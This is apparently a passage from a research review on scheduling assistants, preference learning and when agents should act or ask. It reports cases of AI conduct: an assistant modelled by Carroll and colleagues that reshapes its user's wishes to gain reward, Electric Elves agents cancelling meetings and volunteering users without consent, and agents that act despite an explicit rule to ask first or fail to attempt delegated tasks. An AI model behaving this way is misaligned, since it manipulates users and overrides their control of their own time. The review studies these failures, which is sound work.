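|---|---|---|
| Felt relaxed at work (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.60 | −0.10 |
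| Felt excited at work (1 to 5) | +0.73 | −0.20 |
| Felt bursting with energy (1 to 7) | +1.00 | +0.70 |
| Felt strong and vigorous (1 to 7) | +0.73 | +0.66 |

The gains in relaxation and excitement may well come from Focus Time. The gains in energy and vigour mostly don't. Saha and Iqbal suggest that answering weekly questions about work may have helped people reflect on it. Everyone in the study had volunteered to try the feature, and some of the benefit may have come from its novelty.

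People used their protected hours for more than focused work. They mentioned focused work in roughly three-quarters of about 90 weekly reports, email and other messages in two-thirds, and taking a break in nearly half. They said they had planned what to do in only a quarter. A break that nobody can book over may still be what a tired person needs, and it might explain why people felt more relaxed.

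Thirteen of the 15 users said they would probably keep the feature. Users complained mostly about control. One "disliked the computer doing it for me" and wanted to choose the times and durations. Others weren't ready to focus when the time came, and one missed a meeting with their boss because the feature had silenced the alert.

Microsoft sells Focus Time, and Iqbal helped to write both papers, so evidence from elsewhere would be valuable. Meta has tried a different design with its engineers. According to *Workgraph Personal Focus vs. Interruption for Engineers at Meta*, the company's software blocks chat notifications once someone has been working on code for 12 minutes. This avoids scheduling focus time when the person isn't ready to focus, but it doesn't help someone whose meetings never leave them 12 minutes to work on code.

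### How hard an assistant should press

If a student can remove Thursday's writing block with one click, the block hardly limits them. If they can't remove it, it will sometimes hold them to a bad plan, and after a few weeks like that they may delete the assistant. Allcott and colleagues call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

A delay might avoid some of both problems. Suppose that checking email now would bring the student 6 units of relief but lose 10 units of progress later, and that the student counts anything later at half its value. The relief counts for 6 and the lost progress for 5, so the student opens the inbox. If the inbox opens only after five minutes, the relief also comes later and counts for 3, so the student goes back to writing. But if the landlord needs an answer by noon and replying is worth 14, the reply still counts for 7, which is more than the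 5 for lost progress, so the student waits the five minutes. In this example, the delay prevents the impulsive check and allows the necessary one, and the assistant doesn't need to tell them apart.

A delay works only if the temptation fades before it ends, and nobody knows how long that takes for email. Allcott and colleagues varied the delay in their trial. When people with limits ran out of time, some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. The 22-minute reduction is an average over all five versions. As of June 2026, the researchers had not published a comparison of the versions, which would be the most useful result for a designer.

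Until then, the case for moderate pressure rests partly on how many people keep using a tool. In an invented example, a strict limit that saves 40 minutes a day but that only three in ten people keep would save an average of 12 minutes per person, while a gentler one that saves 20 minutes and that eight in ten keep would save 16. Strict tools may not have to lose so many users, since 4% of people permanently opted out of Phone Dashboard's limits. But Phone Dashboard's users had set their own limits and could loosen them for the following day.

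An experiment in Germany also supports moderation. For a week, some participants gave up their smartphones, some used them for an hour less each day, and some carried on as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports that both changes raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down. The participants estimated their own phone use, which people do badly, so it isn't certain how much either group changed its use.

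Pressure may not have to be permanent, either. In Allcott and colleagues' trial, people paid to cut down on the apps were still using them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. A student who wants to write in the mornings might ask the assistant to be strict for a month and then ease off. If the habit disappeared when the assistant eased off, they could ask for another strict month.

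Users differ too much for one level of strictness to suit everyone. In the same trial, 42% of people were happy with how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Limits also helped people more if they already wanted to cut down. An assistant that locked everyone's inbox during writing hours would annoy many people who have no trouble with self-control.

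It would make more sense to start with a reminder and offer something stronger to users who say they regret ignoring it. The student could choose a five-minute delay before the inbox opens, or a rule that changes to a writing block take effect only the next day, as with Phone Dashboard's limits. Calendars need more exceptions than phones because a student shut out of email may miss a message from their supervisor, which matters more than missing some videos on Instagram. The student should be able to name a few people whose messages always get through, and to turn the whole thing off when a child is ill. If the student keeps turning it off without a reason like that, a longer delay is unlikely to help, and the plan itself needs to be reviewed.

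## Whether an assistant can learn what its user wants

A student who keeps unlocking the inbox during writing hours may have little self-control, a bad plan or a demanding supervisor, and the assistant's log could look the same in all three cases. Researchers who want software to learn from such logs usually start with a model of how people choose, then use it to infer people's values from their choices.

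### Working backwards from choices

The standard model assumes that people tend to pick the option that is better for them, but not every time. With two options, A and B, it is:

chance of choosing A = e^(α × value of A) / (e^(α × value of A) + e^(α × value of B))

Here *e* is about 2.718, and α measures how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose an hour of writing is worth 1 unit more to the student than an hour of email. The student then picks writing 50% of the time if α is 0, 73% if α is 1, and 95% if α is 3.

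To learn values, software applies the formula in reverse. It calculates how likely each possible set of values is to produce the recorded choices, and gives more weight to those that fit. If the student wrote on 73 mornings out of 100, a difference of 1 with an α of 1 fits well, but so does a difference of 10 with an α of 0.1, because only the product of the two affects the choice. This is harmless if α stays constant, since a wrong α scales all the estimated differences equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the student's α falls to 0.25 by late afternoon, they will pick writing only 56% of the time, and an assistant that still uses an α of 1 will estimate that writing matters to them a quarter as much in the afternoon as in the morning.

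A more serious weakness is that the formula treats every mistake as random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices. But someone who gives in to email every morning makes the same mistake each time, and the formula will count that as a preference for email.

### The report that never gets started

In an invented example, an engineer has a report to write and an hour free at two every afternoon. In ten working days, she does no work on the report. She may not want to write it, she may be procrastinating, or her colleagues may keep taking the hour. In this example, α is 2 and the numbers are as follows.

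| Explanation | What an hour on the report is worth to her, compared with the alternative | Chance that she postpones it on a given day | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't want to write it | −1 | 88% | Dropping it or handing it over |
| She procrastinates | 4 (10 of later benefit minus 6 of effort), but it feels like −1 because she counts later benefits at half | 88% | A delay or lock on the alternatives |
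| Colleagues interrupt her | 4 | 88%, because they take the hour that often | Declining their meetings |

Under each of the three explanations, the chance of ten postponements in a row is 28%. An assistant that started by assigning the explanations equal probability would therefore still do so after ten postponements, or even a hundred. If it guessed wrong, it might lock the inbox of a user whose real problem was interruptions from a colleague.

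Other kinds of evidence could help. If the report got written during a week when the colleagues were away, that would suggest their interruptions had caused the delay. The assistant could also ask on Friday whether to book the following Wednesday for the report. A procrastinator would accept, just as the student is happy on Sunday to plan Thursday's writing. Someone who didn't want to write the report would have no reason to accept, though she might do so to look diligent.

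Putting off a task can also be reasonable, because tomorrow may be a better day for it. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) asked whether an observer could distinguish such delay from procrastination by watching when people finish tasks. They assumed that the observer knows the exact probability that a person finishes on each day, which is better data than any assistant will have. They also assumed that the costs and benefits of finishing come from the same probability distribution every day.

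Knowing when someone finishes a task isn't enough to tell how biased they are towards the present. If they become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, some pattern of costs will explain this for any degree of bias, including none. The proof covers people who foresee their own procrastination perfectly and people who don't foresee it at all. In one example, the person had no such bias, and the observer knew the average and spread of the costs but guessed the wrong shape for their distribution. The observer then estimated that the person counted the future at between 56% and 82% of its proper weight. A planner that labels users procrastinators because they finish on the last day could easily mistake an unbiased person for a biased one in the same way.

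Heidhues and Strack found that the observer did better when also told, each day, what the person would pay to be rid of the task. In their example, the observer could learn almost nothing about the bias from five days of answers but could estimate it closely from twenty, provided the observer already knew how patient the person was in the long run. Few engineers would answer such a question about their report every workday for four weeks.

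### Separating values from errors

The difficulty extends beyond deadlines. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which covers everything they want, and a planner, which covers how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the person's wants and produces exactly the behaviour observed. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation alone can't reveal what the person wants.

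That leaves some odd explanations of the engineer's behavior alongside the sensible ones. She may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does each afternoon. She may want nothing and act automatically, or she may hate how she spends her afternoons and always pick the worst option available.

A scientist would normally reject such readings by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that the odd readings are among the simplest. Each needs little more than a record of her behaviour and a line or two of code. They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible reading takes more because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They also show that reversing a sensible reading, so that she wants the opposite of everything and plans in reverse, makes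 it hardly any longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity even to tell whether she likes something or loathes it.

An assistant relies on the first of these odd readings when it follows its user's habits. That reading works well enough for many choices, but the assistant didn't learn it from the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that software needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Most of these are easy to supply, such as the assumption that people don't always choose what they hate. People understand each other because they share assumptions of this kind, but they don't share all of them. They may disagree, for example, about whether a lawyer who works until midnight is ambitious or unable to stop. A designer has to settle that question before the software can learn anything from the lawyer's evenings, and if Infante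 and colleagues are right about Joe and his cake, there may be no fact about what the lawyer really prefers.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown that software can learn people's preferences once someone supplies such an assumption. They assumed that people may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay. With a multiple of 1 and delays in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as only 55, so the person takes the $100. A month ahead, the person prefers the $110, because $110 in 31 days counts as 3.44 and $100 in 30 days as 3.23.

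One program modelled many possible people, who differed in tastes, beliefs, reliability, discounting and whether they foresaw their own temptations. It was then given a simulated walker's choices of where to eat. The walker went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. A program that didn't model temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The one with hyperbolic discounting assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, because a detour makes sense for someone who wants to eat there and doesn't trust themselves to walk past the doughnut shop.

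The engineer's behavior might provide similar evidence. If she books a room without wifi, or promises a colleague a draft by Friday, she is more likely to be a procrastinator who wants the report done than someone who would be glad to see it dropped. An assistant can use that evidence if it accounts for procrastination, but not if it assumes her errors are random.

Still, 59% is modest confidence, and Evans and colleagues checked it against human opinion because the walker wasn't real. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to confirm much. In another experiment, people had to explain a single trip with no background information. Both they and the program thought a mistaken belief or a preference for a particular shop was a more likely explanation than temptation. Likewise, the engineer may just think the report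 is due next month.

Researchers continue to refine these models, and *Delta Matters*, by Akagi and Kurashima, extends a related one meant for designing interventions for people who don't follow their plans. But the method can still find only the biases that someone has written into it. A program that models temptation but not pushy colleagues will attribute the engineer's lost afternoons to temptation.

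### Whose choices a calendar records

At work, pushy colleagues have a large influence on people's calendars. In *Rhythm of Work*, Sun, Mok and colleagues (2023) compared what people at a large technology company said about meeting times with what their calendars contained. They surveyed 165 employees, analysed 6.9 million online meetings among 211,000 workers in October 2022, and linked the two sources for 101 people who agreed.

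Most people had clear preferences. About 36% wanted no meetings at the start or end of the day, 21% wanted them all in the morning and 12% all in the afternoon. Only 3.5% of the hours they chose as good for meetings fell before eight or after six. Sun and colleagues then sorted the linked employees into those who preferred mornings, the middle of the day or afternoons, and looked at when they met. The groups' preferences barely showed across all the meetings they attended. When the researchers counted only meetings people had organised themselves, the morning group's meetings peaked before noon and the afternoon group's after it.

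So these calendars did contain evidence of what their owners wanted, but other people's choices obscured it. For example, a manager who likes morning meetings might organise five a week and put four of them before noon. Colleagues and customers might invite her to fifteen more, six of them before noon. Her calendar would then have ten morning meetings and ten afternoon ones, and an assistant that counted them all would conclude that she has no preference.

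One employee told the researchers, "The biggest problem is that I don't control my calendar," explaining that customers and a team lead set most of the times. Another worked with people in the US, Europe and Asia, so no hour suited everybody. People with less than an hour of meetings a day had most of them around noon, while those with more than five hours had them throughout the day because the good slots had run out. Breaks became more frequent until people had about four hours of meetings a day, then less frequent as the gaps filled up. An assistant that sees a person with seven hours of meetings and no breaks might wrongly infer that they like to work straight through.

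The obvious remedy is to learn mainly from meetings the user organised, much as Oh and Smith's agent gave less weight to what people accepted from their bosses. But organisers also have to fit around everyone else, and an employee who only receives invitations leaves hardly any evidence, though such a person may need the help most. The study also covered only one company and concerned when people like to meet, which is easier to learn than whether a meeting is worth having. An accepted invitation shows only that the user didn't refuse, not what they would otherwise have done with the hour, which often isn't in the calendar.

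### When the assistant changes what its user wants

The discussion so far assumes that the user's preferences don't change while the assistant learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order a burger. This resembles the student's conflict between Sunday and Thursday, but here the assistant may also influence what Alice wants. If developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up content with her diet, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

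The same thing could happen to a student's evenings. In another invented example, a student at first values a week of free evenings at 2 and a week of evenings full of work at −4. After two full weeks, the student gets used to being busy and values each such week at 5.

| Over ten weeks | Evenings free | Evenings full |
|---|---|---|
| Each week judged by the student's tastes at the time | 20 | 32 |
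| Every week judged by the student's original tastes | 20 | −40 |

An assistant that tries to maximize the sum of the student's weekly ratings will fill the evenings, and the student will report being happy with the result. Carroll and colleagues show that recommender systems trained on engagement over time come close to this objective.

An assistant that planned only five weeks ahead would leave the evenings free, because filling them brings no reward for six weeks. But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but loses trust later. The calendar equivalent might be a day of quick, easy tasks that earns a good rating that evening but makes no progress on the thesis. An assistant with a short horizon would keep scheduling such days.

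Judging everything by the user's original tastes would hold someone who was overworked and proud of it when they installed the software to that attitude for good. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

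They compare eight such standards, and each either rewards influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious standard, the assistant may act only if every version of the user that could result would be at least as happy with the outcome as with having no assistant. In several of their examples, the assistant can meet this standard only by doing nothing.

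These results concern incentives in small mathematical models. Carroll and colleagues didn't measure whether any product changes its users in this way, and they are fairly hopeful, since people help friends through changes of mind all the time without a theory of whose preferences count. A planner could do a little of this by keeping the student's answers from September and bringing them up in January. The student could then see that free evenings used to matter to them, and decide whether they had outgrown that or only got used to being busy.

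### A simulated year of clashing meetings

The best direct test of whether language models can learn a user's priorities from a calendar is CalConflictBench. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) introduced it. The benchmark has ten synthetic users at two invented organisations, each with a year of appointments and a hidden set of priorities that depends on their job. The researchers wrote these priorities after interviewing people who do such jobs. The assistant faces 104 clashes per user. In the main test, each clash involves five overlapping events, and the assistant has to accept one and decline the others. It can see up to twenty earlier clashes and what the user decided.

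GPT-5 chose wrongly about 35% of the time, compared with 80% for picking at random, so it predicted well what people in such jobs tend to put first. But it mostly failed to learn the individual's preferences. Its error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first, and several other models got slightly worse.

Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do better. Their system, PEARL, lets the model keep up to ten short notes on the user's priorities and revise them after each clash. Training rewards correct decisions throughout the year. It also gives a bonus for consulting or updating the notes, which shrinks as the year goes on, and a bonus for ranking the right event near the top, which grows.

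| System | Wrong decisions over the year | Change in errors, first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 45% | +3% |
| Qwen3-4B with notes, untrained | 41% | −5% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on correct answers | 27% | −33% |
| PEARL | 12% | −76% |

PEARL made 55% fewer errors than the strongest alternative that Li and colleagues trained. If its error rate fell steadily, it went from about 19% at the start of the year to 5% at the end. Notes alone helped very little, so the gain came from learning what to write down and how to use it. This is evidence that software can learn a person's priorities from feedback, at least when those priorities are of a suitable kind.

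The synthetic users are easier to learn from than real ones because they follow fixed rules, every clash has one right answer, and the assistant learns that answer each time. Li and colleagues point out that real people also decline meetings because they are tired, stressed or not in the mood. PEARL may also have benefited from training on people with the same jobs as those in the test, because the researchers pooled calendars from four invented organisations before splitting them at random into training and validation data.

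The right answers also reflect a view about priorities. In a sample clash, a doctoral student must choose between an equipment check, a planning meeting, work on a script, a reading group and a careers workshop. The correct choice is the equipment check, and the workshop comes last because it is easy to reschedule. That ranking is sensible on any one afternoon, but an assistant that learned the rule thoroughly might never send the student to a careers workshop, for the same reason that a planner that rewards urgency may never schedule work on the thesis.

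Much stronger models than GPT-5 have come out since and might do considerably better, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published results for them on CalConflictBench. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer calendar test, but it measures how well several assistants coordinate without revealing private information, not how well one of them learns what its user wants.

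### Learning when help is welcome

Other recent work covers assistants that offer help unasked and have to learn when people want it. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026) notes that few moments in a day are worth an interruption, so each user provides few examples of a good time to interrupt.

One way round this is to have the assistant practise on simulated people. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that made suggestions to 32 simulated people, each with a personality and a daily routine, and learned from their ratings. Its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. A language model generated the ratings, and three graduate students who checked a sample found about 91% of them reasonable. This suggests that the assistant learned to please its simulated raters, who may be more consistent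 than real people.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on a simulated week in the lives of 1,000 invented people. This was meant to teach it how preferences commonly differ, for example on when to interrupt, which areas of life to put first and how much to do without asking. The assistant then adapted to each user from simple feedback, on their own device. In a study with 34 real users, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. These results are encouraging, but PTIME's users were satisfied too, and its designers never managed to show that it had learned its users' preferences.

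Developers have also begun to make assistants more cautious about inferring preferences from habits. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) watches what its user does and briefly summarizes the user's intentions. Its instructions forbid it to treat a recurring task as a preference, which would stop it from concluding that the student loves email. This rule is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, written in plain English, presumably by someone who had seen an assistant make that mistake.

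Another approach is to have the assistant keep track of what it doesn't know. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes tasks in which the user's stored preferences aren't enough, because the right action depends on a fact that the assistant has to ask about or look up. If someone likes to walk to meetings unless it is raining, the assistant has to check the weather. *Vision* (2026) proposes that assistants also distinguish between what they haven't yet learned about a user and real variation in what the user does. If a student has written at night three times, a few more weeks may show whether they like to. If they have written fifty times at night and fifty times in the morning, with no pattern, more data won't reveal a favourite time, because the student probably doesn't have one.

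## When the assistant should act, ask or do nothing

An assistant that can't tell whether a student likes to write at night still has to decide what to do about Thursday evening. It can book the time, ask the student, or leave the evening alone. An assistant that usually guesses right has the same choice to make, because some wrong guesses do far more harm than others.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz describes a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. He developed it while building LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that helped people schedule from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment or check the calendar. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning from what each user did next. It then compared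 the expected benefit of each option.

### Horvitz's rule

The rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the chance that the user wants a change, then

value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The same sum gives the value of asking and of doing nothing, and the assistant picks whichever is highest.

In an invented example, an email suggests moving a student's supervision meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, and p is the probability that the student wants the change. Moving the meeting without asking is worth 2 if the student wants the change and −10 if not, because the supervisor will give Tuesday's slot to somebody else. Its expected value is therefore 2p − 10(1 − p). Asking first always leads to the right result, but the interruption subtracts 0.5, so the expected value is 2p − 0.5. Doing nothing is worth 0.

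| Chance that the student wants the change | Asking | Acting, if a mistake costs 10 | Acting, if a mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 | −8.8 | −0.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 98% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.25, but acting is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.95. If the supervisor keeps Tuesday free until the student confirms, the change is easy to undo and the loss from a mistake is 1, so acting is the best choice when *p* is above 0.5.

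The benefit of a wanted change drops out of the comparison between acting and asking, since the student gets it either way. Acting is better whenever

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

If a mistake would inconvenience the user less than a question would, the assistant should never ask, and should either make the change or leave the schedule as it is.

The harm from each choice depends on what the user is doing. If the student is in the middle of a difficult paragraph and the harm from an interruption is 1.5, asking is the best option only when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.85. If the harm is 1.7, asking is never the best option. The assistant can often avoid this harm by waiting for a break. Horvitz found that people took longer to start scheduling after opening a long message than a short one, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer messages. He also notes that the threshold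 for acting is higher when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

When LookOut acted, it only opened an appointment form with its guesses filled in, and the user edited and saved it. If LookOut couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz thought software should do less when it is unsure. Users could set the values of the outcomes themselves, or just set the two thresholds.

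*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied similar reasoning to language models. Its agents compared the expected gain from asking a question with the effort the user would need to answer it. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence threshold. Developers don't have to tune a threshold for each task, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the user's effort.

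### Four mistakes by a team of office agents

The example assumes that the student answers. In June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using Electric Elves, a system whose users often didn't answer. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday could follow its user's location through a handheld device with GPS, tell colleagues that the user was running late, reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for talks and order lunch.

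According to the project's retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), the researchers set out to study how agents coordinate with each other and hadn't anticipated the research problem of how much each agent should decide alone. They called their approach to this problem adjustable autonomy, in which an agent decides, case by case, whether to act itself or hand the decision to a person.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the first version of Friday, which learned decision trees, as the Calendar Apprentice had. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It learned one tree for choosing what to do and another for deciding when to ask.

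Early tests went well, but when Friday had learned to ask about something, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in meetings while a Friday waited for its user to say whether they were coming. The researchers then made Friday decide for itself when the user didn't reply within five minutes. After that change, they left the system running day and night, and it made four memorable mistakes.

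Friday, Tambe's scheduling assistant, cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had generalised too far from its training examples, and its decision tree did not account for how much worse it was to wrongly cancel on the director than on anyone else.

Pynadath's assistant, Friday, cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. It had asked him first, but he didn't answer within the five-minute limit, so it had to choose. The limit did not depend on where the user was. People took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but an hour on a handheld. Under the researchers' later model of reply times, those averages mean that about 63% of people at their desks would answer within five minutes, but only 8% of people with a handheld.

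A third Friday agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It applied its learned rule correctly each time, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else, and the agent didn't plan far enough ahead to determine that one long delay would be better than dozens of short ones.

Finally, Tambe's assistant, Friday, volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. As before, it had generalised from too few examples, and the time limit had forced it to decide.

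### Planning for silence

The researchers concluded that neither waiting for the user nor taking over after a fixed time would work, and that Friday needed a plan for what to do if nobody answered. Such a plan could combine handing the decision to the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, and making the decision itself. They valued a decision made at time *t* as

EU(t) = EQ(t) − W(t)

EQ is the expected quality of the decision, given who makes it. It depends on how likely that person or agent is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. W is the harm done by waiting for the decision, such as the time colleagues lose sitting in a meeting room. To value a whole plan, the software multiplies the value of a decision at each possible moment by the probability that it comes at that moment, then adds up the results. Postponing does some harm itself, but it slows the build-up of harm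 from waiting.

Suppose a meeting starts at three and the assistant Friday doesn't know whether its user will make it. In this invented example, the user's own decision is worth 10 and Friday's guess is worth 2. The user has an even chance of replying before three. If no reply comes, Friday can postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes, which subtracts 1 and gives the user another even chance to reply. If Friday neither decides nor postpones, the colleagues' wait subtracts 20 on average.

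| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 0 |
| Ask, and decide at three if there is no reply | 6 |
| Ask, postpone at three if there is no reply, then decide at quarter past | 7.5 |

The first version of Friday used the second plan, then something like the third with the time limit. The fourth plan is best here, but if the penalty for postponing were more than 4, as it might be for a full lecture hall, Friday should decide at three. Scerri and colleagues proved that no single plan is best in every situation.

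The new Friday therefore made a separate plan for each meeting using a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. The method assigned an action to each of about 2,800 situations, which differed in where the user was, how close the meeting was and how often Friday had already postponed it. The researchers heavily penalized a third delay and effectively ruled out a fourth. A wrong cancellation now also carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. When it was unsure and the user didn't respond, it could postpone the meeting instead of guessing.

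For a small meeting, the researchers estimated that the assistant deciding alone was worth 14.8. Asking first and then deciding was worth 41.9 if the user was in the office and 31.4 if the user was away from the department. For a large meeting where the user was away and had only a passive role, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. Scerri and colleagues point out that Horvitz's rule can't be used to distinguish these cases because it has no term for a late or missing reply.

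As the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday's plans involved more questions at first, then fewer. When the penalty was low, Friday could reschedule without asking, because an error hardly mattered. When it was very high, Friday could safely leave the meeting where it was. Friday needed the user's judgement most when the penalty was moderate. A designer who assumed that higher stakes always call for more questions would interrupt people about changes that the assistant should not make.

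### Seven months with Friday

Ten people relied heavily on the system until December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and for most of them Friday made at least half of those changes without asking. The new version never repeated the old one's serious mistakes. Its errors were usually small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Friday also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and settled five of them without a human decision.

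People rarely emailed each other about delays any more, and they often ordered lunch through the system. But although the assistant was supposed to adapt to when its users arrived, some began arriving at meetings a minute or two early in case it decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy because their location was always on a web page.

The designers were among the users, there was no comparison group, and Scerri and colleagues admit they couldn't establish whether Friday's decisions were the best ones. Still, the same people used both versions in the same office, so the disappearance of the serious mistakes is good evidence that planning ahead helped.

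Some users wanted guarantees that no calculation could override, so the researchers let them set constraints. A constraint could forbid an outcome, and some people used this to stop Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. It could also require Friday to ask instead of acting alone in certain situations. In one example, the user required Friday to check with them five minutes before a meeting when colleagues had already heard whether the user was coming. If the constraints ruled out everything Friday could do in some situation, Friday had to plan ahead to avoid that situation.

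Together, the users came up with ten different constraints, though no single user supplied all ten. Combined, the constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the plan, but they still left Friday many decisions to make. People can name a few things that an assistant must never do with their time, but they can't write a rule for every situation.

### When people want an agent to ask

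In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026), participants read logs of an agent's week and rated it as if they were its user. In one log, the user is learning a language and lets the agent book 15-minute review sessions, but tells it, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session to a free slot and only then tells the user, who can delete the session at any time.

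This mistake looks minor under Horvitz's rule, but the 30 participants didn't treat such mistakes as minor. Across the study's logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped following its user's wishes about asking, even though its work was always correct. Trust rose by 1.27 when an agent went back to following them. In a log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants thought the agent's last action was entirely appropriate.

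Deleting a session restores the calendar but not the user's trust, so the harm from a mistake should include lost trust as well as the effort of undoing the change. In the earlier example, if an easily undone mistake also does 3 units of harm through lost trust, the total harm is 4 instead of 1, and the threshold for acting rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

Unnecessary questions also annoyed people, but less than acting without required approval. Participants chose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about asking but left the work slightly incomplete, and one that ignored those wishes but completed the work. They picked the first agent 68% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15% of the time when the user had told the agent to go ahead alone. In the latter case, they mostly preferred the agent that asked anyway and completed the work.

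These were imaginary users with explicit rules, so the results show how people judge an agent that disobeys an instruction. An agent that booked a session when nobody had mentioned approval might lose less trust. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) looked at cases of that kind. In one pair of scenarios, an agent considers the same calendar edit after being told either to move a meeting to three o'clock or only to check tomorrow for conflicts and report them. Across twelve such pairs, all ten language models tested were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when nobody had requested the action. Among the three people who labelled the scenarios, the share of votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%.

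The three labellers, all computer science students, also disagreed about when an agent should ask. They were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios in the full test, which also covered files, messages and purchases. Their disagreement suggests that no default will suit every user. Explicit rules work much better. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy, they followed it at least 97% of the time, which supports letting users set constraints, as Friday's users did.

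Without a written rule, a model's recommendations don't reliably predict what it will do. Every model Pochampally tested asked less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged somebody else's proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Oh and colleagues found the opposite fault in longer simulations with nine models, three of which Pochampally had also tested. When users had told agents to go ahead alone, the agents failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of cases. Newer models may do better at both, but a company would have to watch its assistant at work to find out.

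### Which changes to leave to the assistant

Comparing the expected loss from a mistake with the loss from asking a question is a fairly good way to sort calendar changes. The assistant should act when the expected loss from a mistake is lower. The values below are invented, and a question again counts as a loss of 0.5.

| Change | Chance that the user wants it | Cost if unwanted | Expected loss | Better option |
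|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add travel time before an appointment | 95% | 1 | 0.05 | Act |
| Move a private reading hour to later in the day | 70% | 1 | 0.3 | Act |
| Move a meeting with three colleagues | 90% | 6 | 0.6 | Ask |
| Decline lunch with an old friend | 90% | 10 | 1.0 | Ask |
| Cancel a weekly research meeting | 97% | 30 | 0.9 | Ask |

The assistant should ask before cancelling the research meeting, even though it is most confident about that change, but it can move the reading hour without asking even when it has little confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general. Emailing the wrong person is harder to fix than opening the wrong file, so sending an email needs a human check more, even if both actions are equally likely to be wrong.

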